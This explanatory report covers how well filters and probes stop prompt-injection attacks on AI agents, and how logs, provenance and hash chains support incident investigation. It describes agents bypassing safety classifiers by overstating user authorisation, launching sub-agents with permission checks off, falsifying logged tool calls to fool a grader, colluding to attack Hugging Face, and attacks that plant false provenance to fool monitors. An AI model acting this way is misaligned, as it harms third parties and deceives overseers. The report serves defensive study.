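The attacker in Gray Swan's 40 coding scenarios was Shade, an automated system that combines search, reinforcement learning and lessons from human testers. The table shows results for the stronger of Shade's two versions, with 200 attempts per scenario. All four models used extended reasoning.

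| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

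The probes cut the success rate per attempt by about 80% for Opus 5 and 77% for Fable 5.1, a much larger effect than the open text classifiers had in Nasr and colleagues' tests. But the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded hardly changed.

Converting the percentages to counts shows that the two measures are consistent. Without probes, an average of 114 of the 200 attempts at each Fable 5.1 scenario succeeded. With probes, the average fell to 26, and most scenarios still had at least one success.

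Against the older version of Shade, the same kind of reduction kept many scenarios from being broken. Probes lowered the attack success rate for Opus 5 from 2.68% to 0.39%, or from about five successes per scenario to fewer than one, and the number of broken scenarios fell from 27 to 11. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell from 9.26% to 2.05% and the number of broken scenarios from 31 to 18. A probe can therefore keep out a persistent attacker whose attacks would seldom work without it, but not one whose attacks would usually work.

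The probes cut the attack success rate on Sonnet 5 by only 19%, and by only 7% (from 40.30% to 37.51%) with extended reasoning turned off. Anthropic doesn't explain why the effect was so small, but the probes may tend to miss the same attacks that fool Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 without probes was about as hard to attack as Opus 5 with them, so the choice of model mattered as much here as the filter.

### Few tries and many tries

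The probes reduce an attacker's chance of success most when the attacker has only one or two attempts. The first three rows of this table apply the formula for success within *k* attempts to Fable 5.1's averages, assuming every scenario is equally hard. The last row shows the observed share of scenarios that Shade broke.

| Attempts | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 13% |
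| 3 | 92% | 34% |
| 10 | over 99% | 75% |
| 200 (observed) | 95% | 90% |

The formula overestimates the chances of a successful attack within three or ten attempts, because in some scenarios all 200 attempts failed. Even so, the probes protect well against a single attempt, less well against a handful, and hardly at all against hundreds.

The probes also cause more attempts to fail, which gives a defender more chances to notice the attacker. Suppose a defender notices one failed attempt in ten and shuts the attacker out. At Fable 5.1's average rates, the attacker would succeed before being noticed 93% of the time without probes and 59% of the time with them. The probes therefore help a company more if it tracks failed attempts.

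These averages are a poor guide to bulk email attacks, because a given probe will probably catch either nearly all copies of the same text or nearly none.

Anthropic plans to make the stronger Shade its main coding test. Like the older version, it had practised on the test scenarios, so the absolute attack success rates are probably much higher than for an attacker who had never seen the task.

The test could also overstate the effect of the probes. Anthropic doesn't say whether either version of Shade practised with the probes switched on. If neither did, the test shows how well the probes catch attacks written to fool only the model. Attacks written to fool both the model and the probes could do better, as they did against the filters in Nasr and colleagues' study.

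Anthropic also gives no false-positive rate for the probes alongside these results, so readers can't tell from the system card how the probes compare with other filters that catch a similar share of attacks.

### How one classifier can weaken another defence

In the stronger coding test, every successful attack counted against Fable 5.1 actually succeeded against the older Claude Opus 4.8. A cybersecurity classifier, meant to stop people from using Fable for hacking, had diverted those requests to Opus 4.8, as in the earlier test of Fable 5.

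The classifier diverted about 64% of the requests in this test to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so attacks on Opus 4.8 must have succeeded roughly 89% of the time. With the older Shade, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses and Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests, again with no successful attacks.

The evidence that Fable 5.1 is almost immune by itself is weaker than it looks, because the classifier didn't divert requests at random. The attacks that reached Fable 5.1 were the ones that looked least like dangerous cybersecurity work, and they may have been less effective for the same reason. Shade may also have been better suited to attacking Opus 4.8 than Fable 5.1, because Gray Swan had trained the older version of Shade against earlier Claude models. Some attacks in the stronger test succeeded against Opus 5 and Fable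 5 directly, so those models weren't immune.

It makes no difference to the product's users which model followed the attacker's instruction. A safeguard against misuse by users had made the agent easier for outsiders to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

The diversion did no measurable harm in another test, Gray Swan's benchmark of fixed attacks. The product sent about half of the coding runs, and 23% of runs overall, to Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate in the diverted runs (one of 1,653) as in the runs handled by the newer Fable 5.1 (four of 5,471). But an attacker trained on the scenarios succeeded against Opus 4.8 in most cases. A company that had checked the diversion only with the benchmark would have concluded that it was safe.

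Diversion also affects requests from users. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 behaved slightly worse with diversion to older models than without it, because the older models answer some requests that Fable 5.1 would have refused.

A filter's protection also depends on how the agent reacts to being blocked. While monitoring its staff's use of the model, Anthropic found rare cases in which the agent worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In a few cases, it started other agents with the permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and Anthropic believes the model was trying to finish the user's task. No attacker was involved, but a filter is also less reliable against attackers if the agent sometimes bypasses it to finish a task.

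### Computer use and browsing

Probes made less difference when the agent operated a computer through its screen. Anthropic tested this with Shade in 14 scenarios, again with 200 attempts at each.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
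| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% | 1.93% | 6 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 1.46% | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 |

Fable 5.1's 0.07% is two successful attacks in 2,800 attempts, which leaves almost nothing for a probe to improve. The probes removed about a quarter of the successful attacks on Fable 5 and about a third of those on Sonnet 5. The largest effect was on Sonnet 5 without extended reasoning, where the rate fell from 4.86% to 1.04%.

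An older result also suggests that safeguards help only moderately in computer use when the attacker is persistent. For Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards lowered the attack success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, according to VentureBeat. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. In the September tests, agents looked far more vulnerable in coding than in computer use, but Anthropic reports results for the strengthened Shade only in coding. That difference may therefore be due more to the attackers than to the agents.

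Anthropic's best results are for browsing. It made ten attack attempts in each of 110 scenarios in Claude Cowork, whose agent can use a web browser. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, across ten scenarios. With auto mode, which combines the probes with the action classifier, none did. Auto mode also stopped every attack on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and all but one on Fable 5.

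Zero successful attacks in 110 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.7%, even if future attacks are just like those in the test. The bigger limitation is that future attacks may be different. Anthropic reused attacks that professional testers had written against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. These attacks still worked on the newer models without safeguards, so they weren't obsolete, but this was a static test of auto mode. The coding test used an attacker that had at least practised on the scenarios.

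The browser test also doesn't show which part of auto mode was responsible for the result. Anthropic compared the complete system against a set-up with no safeguards, which Claude Cowork never uses because it always runs the probes. Someone deciding whether to turn on auto mode would need a comparison with the probes alone, to see what the action classifier adds.

Diversion to older models also affected these results. The product switched to Opus 4.8 in about 11% of the attempts without safeguards, and 20 of the 29 successes were against that model. Attacks succeeded in roughly one in six of the attempts diverted to Opus 4.8, compared with about one in a hundred of those that Fable 5.1 handled throughout.

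The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a similar earlier result, in which no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios under auto mode. Those attacks hadn't adapted to the defence, so "solved" is too strong a word. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that an outside security researcher found a way past auto mode in Claude Code in August 2026.

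### Comparing developers

Gray Swan's benchmark of 1,804 fixed attacks, chosen because they worked on many models, is the closest thing to a common test for models from different companies. The table shows how often at least one of fifteen attempts succeeded, using figures Anthropic reported in September.

| Model | Success within fifteen attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
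| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| Most other models | 24% to 53% |

Gray Swan tested the Claude models without probes but with the classifiers that divert some requests. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include filters, so the table can't show whether Google's or OpenAI's filters work. It does suggest that most of Anthropic's advantage on this test comes from something other than its probes.

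The comparison favours models that weren't targets when participants wrote the attacks, because participants tailor their attempts to the model they are attacking. Anthropic tried to correct for this by leaving out models that had been targets in the competitions. Even so, a model can do well on the benchmark and badly against Shade. For example, the attack success rate against Opus 5 was 4.8% within fifteen attempts on the benchmark and 90.93% per attempt in the stronger coding test.

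Results from different editions of the benchmark aren't comparable either. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's earlier report gave attack success rates within fifteen attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. In the September report, those rates were 4.8% and 6.5%. Gray Swan's data for the September report included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, which probably explains most of the increase. The September tests were also the first to include diversion to older models, but attacks on Fable 5 were no more likely to succeed after a diversion.

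Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Sol in October. The model was 99.99% robust against direct injections and 97.13% robust against indirect ones, the kind that reaches an agent through email. It therefore failed against 0.01% of direct injections and 2.87% of indirect ones, which made the indirect kind hundreds of times more likely to work. OpenAI's figures use a different scale from the percentages in the table, which count success within fifteen tries at Gray Swan's attacks, so the 2.87% can't be ranked against them.

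Some evidence on Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon comes from PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security services and shares its name with a defence in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, consists of long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor says this is the only benchmark known to have produced a successful attack on the model. If so, the model isn't immune, but its weaknesses have been hard to find with other tests. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that models remain vulnerable, and one success is weak evidence of how often attacks work.

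Anthropic has released newer models since the September tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test it reports, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. On November 9, Anthropic announced Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 still has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so how those safeguards interact with prompt injection remains relevant. The percentages for Fable 5.1 may not hold for Fable 5.2, since success rates changed a great deal between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

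Anyone can download the weights of Beam, a model from the AI company Reflection, and whoever runs a copy decides which filters to put around it, if any. Because Reflection can't guarantee that any filter it tested with will be there, a test of the model alone is more useful than a test with filters. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers the company's own prompt-injection tests as well as outside tests by Gray Swan, including one with Shade and a public challenge that paid people for finding attacks. The report's headline safety figure, that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, is about what users ask for and doesn't measure resistance to injections.

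## What a log of tool calls records

Every defence described so far lets some attacks through or has not been tested against a strong attacker, so someone will eventually need to find out what an agent did and why. How much a log can show them depends mainly on what each entry contains and which software writes it, both of which developers decide in advance.

### One call from the inbox example

A full log entry for the call that sends the private messages might look like this.

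| Field | Entry for the send call |
|---|---|
| Session | An identifier shared by every entry from this task |
| Time | 09:14:07 UTC, from the harness's clock |
| User's request | Summarise my unread mail |
| Tool | Send email |
| Arguments | Recipient: the outside address. Body: the text of three private messages |
| Result | The mail server accepted the message |
| Source of each argument | Recipient: email 7 in the result of the read call. Body: emails 2, 3 and 9 in the same result |
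| Policy rule applied | The agent may send mail, with no limit on recipients |
| Approval | None requested |
| Software and model version | Harness version, model requested, model that answered |

The tool, arguments and result don't look wrong by themselves, because people often ask an assistant to write to an outside address. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent whose log has the same problem. A developer asks the agent to summarise reported issues, and text hidden in one of them makes it send the developer's cloud credentials to an outsider and delete the project's history. The log contains only tool calls that look legitimate. In the inbox entry, the warning sign is that the user asked only for a summary and the recipient's address came from a stranger's email.

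The last row needs two model names because a product may pass a request to a different model, as Anthropic's did when it diverted requests from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8. An investigator who had only the requested model's name would then blame the wrong model.

Ordinary software should write the log entries, not the model. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so they want the harness to write each entry to a store that the agent can't change.

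### Where to make the record

Developers can record a tool call in several places. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and compared 16 logging approaches in detail. Most approaches add recording code to the agent's own software. Four can observe the agent from outside, either as well or instead, for example at a gateway that all its tool calls pass through.

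| Place | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent program | Plans, memory and any reasoning the model writes out | Steps to which developers added no recording code |
| In the harness | Each tool call with its arguments, result, policy rule and approval | What a tool does once it is running, such as other programs that a shell command starts |
| At a gateway between agents and tools | Calls from many agents in one format, including agents whose code the company can't change | Tools that bypass the gateway, and often the user's request |
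| In the operating system | Files opened, programs started and network connections made, whatever the agent's software reports | Why the agent acted, and for which task |

In a small system, the agent program and the harness may be the same piece of software.

In the inbox example, the harness is the best place to log, because it handles both the user's request and the call that sends the mail. A log at the gateway would show the recipient but perhaps not the request for a summary. A log at the operating system would show an encrypted connection to the mail provider, which looks much the same for a harmless email. AgentSight, one of the tools in the survey, avoids part of this problem by monitoring the point where software encrypts and decrypts traffic, so it can capture the agent's exchanges with the model. It does this with eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside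 the operating system.

Records from the operating system are more valuable for coding agents. One shell command can start several programs and change hundreds of files, while the harness may record only the command and the text it returned.

Combining an inside and an outside record would cover more, but software would have to work out which network connection or file change belongs to which task. Wang, Sun and colleagues found only a few approaches that combine the two, and cited two examples.

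### Traces and provenance

Logging software usually links the entries from one task into a trace, which is a tree of records called spans. Each span covers one operation and holds its start and end times, its own identifier and its parent's identifier. In the inbox example, the span for the whole task would be the parent of the spans for three model calls and two tool calls. A separate identifier matches each tool result to the request that produced it.

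A trace shows that the agent read ten emails and then sent one, but not which of the ten led it to do so. For that, the log needs provenance, a record of where each piece of data or each action came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents provenance as a graph that connects pieces of information and steps by different types of link. It distinguishes information that influenced an action from information that supports it. The stranger's email influenced the send call, but nothing the user asked for supports the call. A log with only one type of link, called "source", couldn't record this difference.

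The harness can't observe which words caused the model to request a call. But it can label each piece of text with its origin as it enters the prompt, then search the labelled pieces for the values in a later call. This would find the outside address in email 7. It works less well for values that the model has reworded or calculated, or that appear in several emails.

An attacker may also be able to plant false provenance. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, using recorded runs from AgentDojo. Their monitoring software treated a payee or an email recipient as known if it had appeared earlier in a structured record, such as a contact list. They added one line imitating such a record to runs in which the software had flagged an unknown payee or recipient. The software then accepted the payee in 94% of 403 banking runs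 and the recipient in 99% of 203 office runs.

The repaired software accepted a value only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had requested. None of the planted lines worked after that, and in tests without planted lines, the software flagged the same runs as before. A test without an attacker would therefore have found no difference between the safe version and the unsafe one.

Even with this repair, an attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup can supply false values. Tying a result to a request also shows only which tool returned the text, not whether the text is trustworthy. The stranger's email, for example, would be correctly tied to a genuine request to read the mail.

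### Hash chains and missing entries

Somebody who wants to hide an attack might edit the log afterwards. Developers can make such changes detectable with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short value of fixed length. Changing the text changes the value, and finding another text with the same value is practically impossible. In a hash chain, each entry also stores the hash of the entry before it:

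hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here *eᵢ* is the content of entry *i*, *hᵢ* is its hash and H is the hash function. If entry 2 is the send call and somebody replaces the stranger's address with a colleague's, the entry's hash changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 3. Removing or reordering entries in the middle of the chain also causes a mismatch.

Someone who can rewrite the whole store can recalculate every later hash in the chain and produce a consistent false log. Deleting the newest entries also leaves a consistent chain. The system therefore needs digital signatures, a copy of the latest hash where the attacker can't reach it, or both. Shah and Kathrotia describe two existing systems with such protection. AEGIS signs its entries, and Agent Flight Recorder can publish a single hash covering a batch of entries on a public ledger. In tests on artificial data, Agent Flight Recorder detected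 edits, deletions, reordering and competing versions of the same log. Such protection seems uncommon, since Wang, Zhang and colleagues found little mention of it in the 71 works they reviewed.

Hashing can't reveal a call that the harness never logged. If the agent finds a way to send email without the harness logging it, the entries before and after still link correctly. Numbering the entries wouldn't help, because the missing call never received a number. Hashing also doesn't make an entry accurate. If the harness records the wrong recipient, the false entry still links correctly.

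Shah and Kathrotia list unlogged routes and attackers who flood the log with events as unsolved problems. Their design assumes that nobody has compromised the harness and that the operator doesn't rewrite the stored log. To find a missing entry, an investigator has to compare the log with an independent record, such as the mail server's list of sent messages.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

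OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for software traces. Its conventions for generative AI define the names and meanings of fields so that one company's monitoring software can read another's records. The April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers the fields for a tool call.

| Information | Status in the conventions |
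|---|---|
| Type of operation | Required |
| Tool name | Recommended |
| Call identifier, tool description, type of tool | Recommended if available |
| Type of error | Required if the call failed |
| Arguments and result | Only if the developer turns them on |
| Source of each argument, policy rule, approval | No field |

The span also records the time. A companion document, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, defines fields for the agent's version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that generated the response.

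With the default settings, a log of the inbox attack would show that the agent read mail and then sent mail, but not the recipient or the message, so it would look like the log of an ordinary reply. OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default because it is often sensitive and large. For production systems where either is a concern, it recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference in the span.

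OpenTelemetry's generative-AI conventions are still unfinished. The May issue of Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that version 1.41.0 made the tool name compulsory for naming tool-call spans. Datadog also reports that version 1.42.0 moved all the generative-AI conventions to their own repository in June. According to TrueFoundry, a software vendor, that repository still had the status "Development" and no official release on August 21.

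Software also follows the conventions unevenly. Groves, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, compared three sources of agent traces for a conference talk in May 2026. Strands followed a recent version. OpenLLMetry mixed new fields with old and custom ones, and OpenInference, despite its claimed compatibility, used none of the generative-AI fields. Some teams believed they were sending data in the current format when they weren't. OpenTelemetry's transition plan may contribute to this, because under it existing software should keep sending the old format until the user chooses the new one.

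In May, OpenTelemetry added a component that translates OpenInference and OpenLLMetry records into its own format. Translation can rename a field, but it can't recover a recipient that the original software never stored. Wang, Sun and colleagues add that two records with the same structure can have different meanings.

### Missing approvals and timestamps

Shah and Kathrotia cite a finding, published by Kekatos and colleagues in October 2026, that agent logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The logs were recorded benchmark runs rather than logs of products in use. Kekatos and colleagues examined runs from AgentDojo, attacks from STAC that combine several harmless-looking tool calls, and agent records from R-Judge that people had labelled safe or unsafe.

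| Collection | Records | Records with an explicit approval |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 6,899 | 0 |
| STAC | 483 | 6 (1.2%) |
| R-Judge | 571 | 2 (0.4%) |

All three collections preserve the order of the calls, but none gives the time of any call.

An AgentDojo run can't contain an approval, because the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone. STAC allows the user to send several messages. When Kekatos and colleagues also searched those messages, they found approval in 39 of the 483 attacks, but it came before the harmful step in only three.

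By comparison, τ-bench's rules require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing anything. In 1,039 of its 1,980 recorded conversations (52.5%), the customer gave explicit permission before such a change. So approvals do appear when a test includes someone who can give them, but they are only sentences in the conversation, and monitoring software would have to interpret them.

The lack of timestamps is probably specific to these benchmarks, since ordinary traces record the time of every span. Approvals seem to be missing more widely. OpenTelemetry has no field for them, and Wang, Sun and colleagues found that logging systems record permissions and reasoning less consistently than inputs, results and running times.

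A log that doesn't record approvals can't show whether a risky action was authorised. Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, such as requiring approval before a deletion, and applied them to the AgentDojo runs. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 29.3% of the harmless runs (36 of 123). Because no run contained an approval, the rules flagged every action of a risky type, as a list of keywords would have done.

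One proposed format has twelve fields for each event. It covers approvals, sources and times. It also covers the state of the system before and after the action, which the inbox entry above lacks. It has no field for the user's request, the policy rule or the model version, all of which an investigator would want.

### Recording more than tool calls

An attack may span more than one session. Suppose the assistant saves a note from the stranger's email in its long-term memory and sends the private messages in another session a week later. The tool calls from the second session would contain no trace of the stranger's email.

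Shah and Kathrotia therefore want the harness to make a record whenever information moves between the prompt, the session's history, long-term memory and the outside world. They identify eight such transfers:

- a tool result enters the prompt
- the harness loads rule files, tool descriptions or memories into the prompt
- the harness shortens older messages to save space
- the agent saves a memory
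- the system merges memories
- the agent acts
- the harness undoes earlier work
- one agent delegates work to another

Each record in the log identifies a tool call's input and output text, with labels for the text's source and sensitivity. If an agent saved a note from an email to memory and later sent it, an investigator could trace the note from the send call back through memory to the email.

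The harness has to keep the trust labels whenever it rewrites text. If it summarises the user's instructions together with a stranger's email and drops the labels, the stranger's words may later appear to come from the user. If it gives the summary the lowest trust level of anything in it, the email makes the user's instructions untrusted as well. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted text separately. They cite research in which, for 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, merging memories removed limits on how far to trust a source.

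The design was tested on 120 harmless runs and 120 runs with a planted fault, such as an injection with false provenance or the reuse of an old approval.

| Log | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| All eight transfers | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry-style log led to false alarms because it kept no lasting record of approvals, so permitted actions looked suspicious. Provenance mattered most for finding the cause of a fault. When Shah and Kathrotia removed the links between pieces of text from their own format, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

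The comparison favours their design, because they chose the six kinds of fault and built the format to capture them. Several of the faults, such as a constraint lost from a summary, happen outside any tool call, so a log of tool calls could hardly show them. The 16.7% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of real attacks such a log would explain. In the original inbox example, where everything happens in one session, a log of tool calls with full arguments and results would contain both the stranger's email and the message the agent sent.

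## Investigating an incident from the log

An investigation usually starts with a complaint or an alert. Suppose a colleague of the user in the inbox example learns on Wednesday that a stranger has copies of their private messages. An investigator opens the assistant's log for that week. A shortened version has six entries.

| Entry | Session and user's request | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
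| 1 | A, Monday: summarise my unread mail | Read unread mail | Ten emails, including the stranger's (email 7) |
| 2 | A, Monday | Send the text of emails 2, 3 and 9 to the outside address | Mail server accepted the message |
| 3 | B, Monday: find my hotel booking | Search mail | Two emails from the hotel |
| 4 | C, Tuesday: list last week's invoices | Search mail | Five emails, including email 7 |
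| 5 | C, Tuesday | Save a note to long-term memory, listing the outside address as a contact for invoices | Saved |
| 6 | C, Tuesday | Send an invoice to the outside address | Mail server rejected the message as too large |

### From the harmful action to the repair

To find the harmful action, the investigator searches for mail sent to anyone outside the user's contacts, which turns up entries 2 and 6. This search needs the calls' arguments, which OpenTelemetry doesn't record by default. The user's requests are also useful because they show that neither task involved sending anything. The assistant's answers may not help, since a successful attack can leave no sign in them.

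The source field for entry 2 shows that the recipient's address came from email 7. Without that field, the investigator can still find email 7 by searching the stored results for the address. If the log doesn't store results either, the only copy of the email may be in the mailbox, where somebody could have deleted it.

Even a complete log shows only where the address came from. To test whether email 7 caused the call, the investigator can run the same model on the same stored input, with and without that email, using a fake mail server. The model's output varies, so this takes repeated runs. If the assistant sends the private messages in 12 of 20 runs with the email and in none of 20 without it, the email is almost certainly the cause. The test requires the full prompt and the exact model version.

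Next, the investigator searches the other sessions for email 7, which leads to entry 4 and then to the memory note in entry 5. This search requires a session identifier and a stable identifier for each email. Without them, the investigation might end with Monday's session, leaving the note in memory, where it could influence later tasks. The stranger may also have written to other people in the company, perhaps in different words, so the investigator should search their logs for the outside address as well as for the email.

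The logged results of the tool calls show what left the system. The mail server accepted the three private messages but rejected the invoice. If the log recorded only requests, the investigator would have to assume that the invoice had gone out too. The investigator can check the log against the server's own list of sent mail. Neither record can show what the stranger did with the messages.

To cut off access, the investigator needs to know which credential the assistant used and which policy rule allowed the call. If the log doesn't record this, the safe option is to revoke every credential the assistant could have used, which may interrupt other work. The investigator should also delete the memory note and change any passwords that the three messages contained.

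The investigator can then use the stored inputs from entries 1 and 4 to check the repair. In a test environment, they first confirm that the old version still sends the messages, then run the new version. Without the old version and the exact inputs, a pass might only mean that the test no longer reproduces the attack. A pass also shows only that the repair works against this email, and an attacker can write another. If the repair is a fixed rule about recipients, the investigator can test the rule directly.

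### The Cline release

A prompt injection in early 2026 shows why revoking access is a separate step from fixing the flaw. The developers of Cline, an AI coding tool, used an agent to sort issues, the problem reports people posted to its page on the code-hosting site GitHub. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, the agent could run shell commands and edit files, and any GitHub user could trigger it by opening an issue. The issue's title went into the agent's prompt.

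Security researcher Adnan Khan published the flaw on February 9, and Cline merged a fix about 30 minutes later. Eight days later, someone released an unauthorised version of Cline through npm, a public store of software packages. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says the intruder used a compromised publishing token, a credential that lets its holder release new versions. The package was available for about eight hours.

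Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that an unknown actor exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed. Cline had deleted the vulnerable workflow on February 9, so if the intruder got the token through the injection, they must have stolen it before then. The token still worked on February 17.

Outside records support an earlier start. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* cites GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, for a series of test issues that the suspected attacker opened and closed by January 31. The account's name, "glthub-actions", is easy to mistake for GitHub's own automation when skimming a log. A log identifies an account but not the person using it, so Khan could in principle have run the tests. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Khan denies openly testing on Cline's repository and says the demonstration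 used a copy.

The package was also useful evidence. Cline compared it with the previous release and found only one change, a command that installed another program, the AI agent OpenClaw. This let Cline tell users exactly what they had received. But public records of issues and packages can't show which commands the sorting agent ran in between, or how the token got out. Investigators would need a record of the agent's tool calls to find out.

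### Incomplete and falsified transcripts

Two other investigations in 2026 had far more of the agents' own records. In both incidents, models misbehaved during security tests without instructions from an outside attacker, so neither was a prompt injection.

The first concerned OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. In July, about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research.

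How OpenAI selected the records affected what the investigators learned. They began with about 285 transcripts that contained signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later searched for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. METR says the additional data led it to expand and revise its report significantly.

The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so METR had to reconstruct the order of the actions. It checked its method against exact times for 20 tool calls. To estimate how much was missing, it randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The gaps came partly from resets of the agents' computing environments.

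METR also estimates that more than 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified, so that the record showed one command while a different one ran. The agents wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. All the falsified calls METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out subtler tampering. A hash chain can't reveal entries that were false from the start, but an operating-system log might have shown the commands that ran.

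The second investigation shows that a search can miss an incident even when the records exist. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, describes how Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

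Anthropic had found the three cases by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

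A fuller reading also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July, it said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, as they repeatedly wrote in their reasoning. By September, it had concluded that the reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that Anthropic shouldn't have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about themselves.

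Part of the new evidence came from re-running models from chosen points in the transcripts after editing the evidence they saw, much like the test with and without email 7. When Anthropic made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Investigators can use an agent's written reasoning to decide what to test, but they still have to run the tests.

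### Logs too long to read

People can read six entries, but many agent logs are far too long to read. METR's transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens. At about 0.75 words per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need 50 hours to read one million tokens. Reading 1,300 transcripts of one million tokens each would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

Investigators already use models to read the logs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the July attack. METR also relied on agents, and says a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without them.

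METR used about $400,000 worth of AI to analyze the transcripts, or roughly $300 per transcript, and still found its analysis agents unreliable. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were analyzing. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent description, and the analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as had about 5% of the agents in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that the analysis agents had lied.

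Anthropic found a related weakness in some new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claims to be in a simulation led them to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

Safety filters can also hinder an investigation. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that leading commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the malware, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers. Cybersecurity classifiers also hindered METR until OpenAI turned them off. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a suitable model ready before an incident, partly to keep stolen credentials from leaving their systems during the analysis.

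### How well models investigate system logs

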